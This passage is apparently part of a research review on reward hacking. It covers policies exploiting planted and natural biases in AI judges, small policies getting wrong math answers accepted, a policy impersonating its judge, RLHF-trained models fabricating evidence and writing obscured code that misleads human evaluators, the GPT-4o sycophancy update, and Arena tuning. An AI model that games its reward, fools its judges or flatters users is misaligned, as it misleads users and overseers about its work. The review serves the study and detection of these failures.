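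More importantly, the gap can't be used to detect problems the rubric omits. It measures how closely the policy's normal answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric, so it can keep narrowing while answers become bloated. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap narrowed until the end, but the panel preferred the starting model when it judged without the rubric.

### Biases planted on purpose

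Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoided this by adding known biases to a judge, in a test environment called CHERRL. The training score was

biased score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessings or other kind phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the bonus had noticeably inflated the scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers:

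| Planted bias | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Kind phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Three-part format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The bonus was the same size for every bias, yet the policy exploited some biases within 100 steps and never exploited two others. It tended to exploit a bias sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers. Self-praise would have looked harmless on both datasets if the run had stopped at 400 steps.

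Exploiting a bias could leave a policy worse than the starting model. On an instruction-following benchmark, the starting model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. The policies trained with the word and format biases both scored 27.3, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. This last decline did not show up on Arena Hard, where an AI judge gave the self-praising policy 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3.

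The researchers also built an AI agent to detect exploitation from training logs. It could see the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. By comparing early and late answers, the agent detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred and estimated its start to within 20 steps in five of them. Its estimate for the sixth run, which had the format bias, was 82 steps late, but the format had spread so gradually that the start was hard to define. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases but were less accurate about the timing. Simpler monitors, which read samples of the policy's reasoning and answers one step at a time, missed three of the six, and showing them the scores didn't help.

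The agent's advantage seems to come from looking for changes over time, because an answer that ends with a blessing may look normal on its own. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias with a recognisable feature, which is probably easier to spot than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

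## Judges of mathematics answers checked against the true answers

Each school mathematics problem has a single correct number, so researchers can find every error a judge makes, not just a bias they planted in it. They can hide the correct number from the judge, train a policy on the judge's verdicts, and then check every answer against the key. This check doesn't need a second judge, so errors that two judges share can't distort it.

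Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

acceptance = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

If a policy's accuracy is a, the rate at which the judge accepts its answers can exceed that accuracy by at most 1 − a, which happens when the judge accepts everything. Exploiting the judge can therefore add at most 5 percentage points to the score of a policy that is right 95% of the time, but up to 80 points to the score of one that is right 20% of the time.

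### A model that marks its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as policy and judge. It answered grade-school word problems from GSM8K and marked its own answers without the key. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. By the formula above, the judge must by then have accepted at least 92% of the wrong answers. (Accuracy was low because the required format left little room for working. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason first.)

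Judges from other families made many of the same mistakes. In another experiment, Zhou rewarded an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all accepted it. During training, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen3 judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%, although accuracy hadn't changed. Without the answer key, the held-out judge's increased approval would have looked like transfer.

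Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers didn't help, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same requirement made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to exploit.

Policies trained on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem independently didn't learn to exploit it, but they didn't become more accurate either. Policies trained on the true answers also didn't become more accurate, so the flat accuracy in this experiment doesn't show that a bad reward prevented learning. The evidence of exploitation is the growing share of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

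### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate models as policy and judge and varied both. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, without writing out any reasoning. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty.

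The table shows nine of the twelve pairings and two control runs that used the true answers as the reward. Accuracy is the percentage of answers to 200 held-out problems that were correct, and acceptance is the percentage of the same answers that the training judge accepted. The best gain is the largest gain at any check during training.

| Policy | Training reward | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Best gain, points | Acceptance, start → step 150 |
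|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33 → 9 | +1.5 | 68 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 33 → 25 | 0.0 | 57 → 91 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 33 | +2.6 | 47 → 58 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 33 → 30 | +3.2 | 60 → 88 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 33 → 2 | −3.8 | 62 → 100 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 33 → 21 | −1.8 | 59 → 94 |
| 0.5B | True answers | 33 → 32 | +4.8 | |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 → 43 | +3.7 | 78 → 99 |
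| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 59 | +3.0 | 69 → 90 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 61 → 61 | +3.4 | 66 → 78 |
| 1.5B | True answers | 61 → 65 | +5.5 | |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang logged it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the twelve pairings. Even those gains may not be real, because the standard error on 200 problems is about 3.4 points, and the best of more than 20 checks will tend to look like a gain even if nothing has changed.

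The accepted wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy found all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 accepted answers that the answer checker had marked wrong, 127 had their first error in setting up the problem, 54 in arithmetic and 28 in reading a quantity. A few of the 220 were correct answers that the checker had misread. In most pairings, the wrong answers that the judge newly accepted were shorter than the ones it still rejected, so padding doesn't explain the result. The policy wrote similar mistakes before training, and the judge already accepted some of them, but training made them more common.

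### What the two controls rule out

With a policy this small, accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward and measured accuracy on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The recipe can therefore improve that policy, so its flat accuracy under the judges is probably due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 5.9, so its lack of improvement under the judges can't be attributed to them.

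The control is more informative about the smaller policy's losses, because it shows that the training recipe alone doesn't cause drops that large. After 150 steps of training on true answers, the policy's accuracy was 32%, about where it started. Under the two weakest judges in the table, it fell to 9% and 2%.

The second control deals with apparent learning during training. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the answers the policies wrote during training became more accurate, at least for a while. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on these answers rose from 51% to 74%. But answers are drawn at random from the policy's probabilities during training, while the held-out test always takes the most probable next word, so accuracy can rise in training without rising on the test.

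Suppose a policy's usual answer is right on 60% of problems, but the policy gives that answer only 70% of the time, and its other answers are all wrong. A random sample is right 42% of the time. If training makes the policy always give its usual answer, sampled accuracy rises to 60%, even though the policy can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

Wang measured accuracy on held-out problems after 50 steps, both when the policy sampled at random and when it gave its usual answer. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose 23 points, but the accuracy of its usual answers rose only 3.5, which is within the margin of error. Three other pairings showed the same pattern. The early rise in sampled accuracy is therefore not evidence that the judge taught the policy to solve more problems. It isn't evidence of exploitation either, because training on true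 answers concentrated samples on the usual answer to the same degree by step 50. More consistent sampling still helps someone who draws a single answer, but readers of a study that reports only sampled accuracy could mistake it for new ability.

### The quality of the judge and its lead over the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe exploitation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. When they weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. But this lowered both the judge's absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy, so we can't tell from this result which matters.

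Wang tried to separate them by comparing different policies and judges. The measure of a judge's quality is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its lead over the policy is

lead = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)),

where accuracy is the policy's before training. Depth measures how far exploitation went, as the share of the judge's possible new mistakes that it came to make:

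depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and f is the share it accepted later. If the lead were decisive, the first pairing in each of these two comparisons should have resisted exploitation better:

| Comparison | Policy and judge | Lead | AUC | Steps to a depth of 0.3 | Depth, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
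| 1 | 1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened both times. The judge with the larger lead but lower AUC failed sooner and more completely. Across all twelve pairings, the depth of the failure correlated with AUC at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and with the lead at −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34).

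That favours judge quality, but not conclusively. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. This design therefore barely tests the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the policy.

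Within the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, larger judges held up better than smaller ones, but size was not a useful guide across families. With the smaller policy, judges of similar size ended at very different depths: 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

Outside mathematics too, a judge's agreement with a better judge imperfectly predicts how well it trains a policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with various judges and had three frontier models score the results. The policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although gpt-oss-20b agreed more closely with the frontier models on a fixed set of answers. Very weak judges sometimes left a policy worse than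 before training.

One reason is that a judge's errors matter only if the policy produces outputs that trigger them. At the start of Wang's runs, about three quarters of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 27% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, so in a batch of 64 it would have accepted about 13 wrong answers and 12 right ones. For the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the same calculation gives about 7 wrong answers and 26 right ones. The two judges differ in AUC by only 0.03, but the larger policy gets a much more accurate training signal because most of its accepted answers are right.

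### Predicting which weakness a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. Their judges had an easier task than Zhou and Wang's because they were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. On ordinary answers, six of the seven judges were right 93 to 99% of the time. Yet some judges accepted text that contained no answer. The largest, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2026, marked a single opening brace as correct on 85% of problems.

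For each flawed pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of outputs in a training step, 256 here, it gives the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step:

rewards per step = 256 × (share of outputs with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts).

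In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of outputs and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, which gives 3.3 rewards per step. A second pattern appeared in 0.6% of outputs and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, which gives 1.4 rewards per step. The policy exploited the first pattern, although an audit of the judge alone would have flagged the second as the greater risk.

Lyu and colleagues recorded each pattern's exposure before training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Of 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. They then ran ten more, six of them with patterns chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and four with one pattern blocked. The table counts the runs in which each measure correctly named the first pattern that the policy exploited:

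| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs (12) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two chosen patterns (6) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern blocked (4) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the twelve main runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often. Exposure also predicted fairly well when exploitation would begin. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand, as expected if the policy must be rewarded for a pattern a certain number of times before exploiting it.

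The prediction covers only the first pattern. In three of the six runs with two chosen patterns, the second later replaced the first. Once most outputs in a GRPO group contain the first pattern, another pattern can become more common only if the judge accepts it more often. The second pattern had a higher acceptance rate in all three runs, so acceptance rate matters more later in training.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

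Lyu and colleagues trained policies on a set of hard problems, which the untrained model had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. In the main runs, all the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In seven of twelve pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy set, and no pair showed the reverse.

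The judges accepted flawed patterns equally often on both sets, 14.7% of the time. The difference comes from how GRPO compares outputs within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted output gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

When the judge accepts two of eight sampled answers, each accepted answer has a normalized advantage of 1.62. When it accepts five, the advantage is 0.72. On a hard problem, a flawed output that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it has a strong effect on the policy. Its effect is weaker on an easy problem, where several correct answers are also rewarded.

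GRPO also reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 40% of the time. If it accepts 20% of all outputs, as it might on hard problems, the pattern earns more reward than average. If it accepts 65%, the pattern earns less than average, and GRPO makes it rarer. Exposure distinguished exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better when Lyu and colleagues adjusted it for this. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, which could explain some of the contrast, although the judges' acceptance rates differed by a similar amount on problems from a single source.

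These results depended on planting the patterns first. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy contained any of them, and runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the main runs, Lyu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with ones containing flawed patterns. In the runs with two chosen patterns, the share was 3 to 3.8%, which is closer to what contaminated training data might contain. The experiments are good evidence of which available patterns a policy will exploit first, but they don't show how often such patterns arise on their own. Developers can also calculate exposure only for patterns they already know to look for, which would not have included the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's study.

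### How far results from small models carry over

Larger policies can become more accurate by training against a judge before they start to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge with no answer key. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems, and the policy started slightly below that. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when trained on true answers, so training against the judge produced more than half of the gain that true answers did. Some of this gain may come from the sampling concentration that Wang found.

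Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. This behaviour is closer to the manipulation in Liu and colleagues' study than to the arithmetic slips of Wang's small policies. Training the policy to criticise its own solutions for the judge raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later fall, provided the criticisms were short. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won by exploiting the judge's preference for long replies.

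A judge trained for the task can provide a good training reward even without the true answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training on hard-to-check problems with such a judge led to a mathematics score of 43.4%, compared with 39.6% for training on easy-to-check problems with the true answers. The training problems differed as well as the reward, so the judge may not account for the whole improvement. Wang's judges had no training for the task and answered in a single word.

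*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that learned rewards lack calibration. About 80% of the answers that a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct, and this should stay true as the policy changes. The second condition is difficult to meet. Wang calibrated each judge's scores on the policies' answers before training, but the calibration didn't last, as the acceptance rate then rose without a rise in accuracy.

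Giving the judge the true answers makes judging much easier, at least when the policy rarely writes the kind of text that fools the judge. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics with five kinds of reward, two of them from language-model judges that saw the true answers. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by 28 to 33 points for every trained policy. For any one policy, the gains measured by exact matching and by the judges differed by at most 1.1 points. The starting score of about 61% is low for this model, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish answers in the required form.

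Model size alone didn't prevent exploitation in the range Zhou tested. When Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters marked their own answers, acceptance ended up 53 to 64 points above accuracy at every size. The outcome also varies by chance, so a single run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing only the random seed, acceptance rose sharply in three runs and not at all in the other two.

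## Human approval as the reward

Few tasks have an answer key, so developers often treat people's approval as the final test of a policy. But people make systematic mistakes. When a reward model learns from people's judgements and people also assess the trained policy, their biases affect both the reward and the evaluation.

### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

A reward learned from people's choices can achieve a lot when they can judge the outputs well. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from hired raters. They trained the raters closely because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were poor. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

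Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on these comparisons and used PPO to optimise policies of the same sizes. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summary to the post writer's own 61% of the time. They preferred the summary from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, 43% of the time.

They then had the policies summarise news articles, without any further training. Raters scored these summaries from 1 to 7:

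| Source of the news summary | Average length, characters | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, trained on the Reddit reward | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitating news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training on the Reddit reward raised the rating by 0.84 points. Some of that gain came from length, because raters gave longer summaries higher scores. An extra 100 characters went with a rise of 0.38 points for one model trained on Reddit posts and 0.87 for the other, so the 48 extra characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, at most half of the gain. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, nearly as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). Both the reward model and the policy therefore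 transferred to a new kind of text, although the raters still applied the standards they had learned for the project.

Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On summaries from the policies trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time. When ROUGE selected the best of n summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when a reward model selected them.

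Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the learned reward to train policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the writers' own. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for the policies' summaries rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions correlated negatively with people's choices. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with a gold reward model. The final policies stopped at a KL divergence of 14 to 18, whereas one over-optimised policy had reached 250.

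One weakness of the reward was a bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The raters could detect the decline in quality, probably because a bad summary of a short post is easy to recognise.

### Wrong answers that people accept

On harder tasks, people may have to rely on an answer's own explanation of why it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of RLHF on two such tasks.

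In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another policy of the same size wrote a Python program. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both tasks have known answers. A program counts as correct if it passes all the official tests, an average of 34.

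Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy with PPO on two different rewards, one learned from earlier human evaluations of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward was a fixed rule that a program must pass the two easiest official tests. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points and the other figures as percentages:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
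|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human evaluations | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose under any of the three rewards. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance after training, even though a correct judgement earned them twice as much as a wrong one.

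The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming policy wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own simple tests. In one example, the policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made its error easy to find.

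As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. PPO training alone therefore doesn't explain the main result, which depended on what the reward measured.

The evaluators had little chance to check the answers to the reading questions. To read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times normal speed, so they had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. More time might have reduced the effect.

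Wen and colleagues also designed the programming reward to imitate the evaluators' main weakness, which was limited testing. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49). The result shows that a policy can exploit a weakness that its reward shares with people, but not that a reward model trained on people's judgements of programs would learn the same weakness.

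### What the models could read

A more serious objection is that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could judge how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found this by inspecting the code, and report it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The policy received only a short opening part of the passage. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from this part. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

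They then repeated the training with the Arena reward and gave both models the full passage. They also switched the policy to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Accuracy stayed near chance when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, so most of the improvement came from having the full passage.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, since people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article.

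The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have this effect on a reading task. A policy without access to the relevant evidence can do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively. But people accepted more of its wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that a policy can learn to mislead people from a reward that doesn't depend on the facts.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. Even their improved policy was wrong 28% of the time, and its training may have made those wrong answers more convincing. Their objections apply less to the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow.

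### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues' doubts are about training on feedback from paid annotators. They accept that training on users' ratings has created incentives to mislead people in real products. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own views and plans, so they have more reason than paid annotators to like agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

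The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

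A simple calculation shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the total reward gives user ratings a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w. A flattering reply scores 3 points higher than an honest one on user ratings and 1 point lower on the main reward. Its overall advantage is then

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1.

At w = 0.1, flattery lowers the policy's reward by 0.6 points. If a change raises w to 0.2, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.2 points, so a test of that change alone would find little wrong. After a second change of the same size, to w = 0.3, flattery raises the reward by 0.2 points. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or any test of each change's contribution, so its explanation of the cause remains a best guess.

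Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone, but none of them explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to rely on the favourable evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

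The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the update had added to training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures could show that the policy had learned to please new users, but not whether this was good for them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

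OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting some users try new versions early to give direct feedback. These changes add judges that don't depend on a user's immediate reaction. OpenAI's account gives no figures for sycophancy before or after the update, so it's hard to say how much sycophancy changed.

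### Agreement, accuracy and satisfaction

Public reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave five of them questions in which the user suggests an answer, and measured how often a model that had judged correctly switched to the user's wrong suggestion. The rate ranged from 12% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on one set of questions to 87% for a smaller, older model on grade-school mathematics. Removing the internal direction associated with agreement sometimes helped. It lowered one model's rate from 36.5% to 16.0% but raised another's from 75.6% to 88.7%.

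A reward with this bias doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original policy's high-reward answers. For example, suppose 20% of the original policy's answers agree with a user's mistake. If training multiplies the probability of those answers by an average factor three times that of the other answers, their share rises to 43%.

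Users are often right, so measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the user's claim deserves agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift that labels, among other things, how valid each claim is and how much is at stake.

The most direct recent comparison of accuracy and approval comes from Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last added nothing. They first measured how the versions behaved on benchmarks, including how often the model answered correctly while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer:

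| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view, % | Correct under pressure, % |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8 | 81.9 |
| No added instructions | 71.7 | 59.6 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5 | 8.7 |

In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In another, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the one without added instructions. Yet in a survey that Naveed and Fain cite, truthfulness is the value people mention most often when asked what they want from AI.

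The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the version without added instructions. These results suggest that training on such ratings would discourage a model from becoming more accurate under pressure, but they don't show that it would push the model towards extreme flattery. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small advantage for flattery that a company with millions of ratings could train on.

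The lower ratings didn't come with measurably better outcomes. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they used, and the quality of their final emails, as graded by a language model, didn't differ significantly. However, the accurate version made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than the version without added instructions did.

Neither task depended much on accuracy, since the policy questions have no agreed answer and the emails required few facts. People also gave their ratings soon after the conversations. The study therefore shows that approval and accuracy can diverge, but provides little evidence about which version would benefit users more over months.

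Other experiments that Naveed and Fain cite did find harmful effects. In one, sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In another, sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

### Models tuned for the Arena leaderboard

Developers can also optimise for human approval by choosing which model to release. Chatbot Arena, whose votes supplied one of the rewards in Wen and colleagues' reading task, ranks models by how often visitors prefer their answers. A high ranking brings publicity, so developers have a strong incentive to please voters.

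When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, in an announcement that Willison quotes in *llama 4*. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, but fell to fifth with style control, which corrects for features such as length and formatting. Meta's standard public release later ranked 32nd.

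LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference. It published over 2,000 comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta denied training on test sets and attributed the uneven results people reported to early technical problems with the release.

The difference between the two versions' ranks is much larger than the drop under style control. The experimental version may have pleased voters in ways that style control doesn't measure, such as tone, or its answers may have been better in substance. The ranks alone don't show which explanation is right. They also exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly equal scores.

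Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best is using a form of best-of-n, with voters as the judge. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Picking the highest of several scores produces a gain even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest of 27 such scores would average two standard errors, or about 21 points, above the true value.

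In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the difference between the two entries was ordinary noise because their intervals overlapped. It estimated that private testing gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The two estimates are compatible because more votes mean smaller errors. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, because that figure depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed.

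LMArena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. It concludes that any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model, but that follows only if voters' preferences reliably measure quality. If voters overrate confident, well-formatted answers, a version selected for those features will keep its advantage however many people vote.

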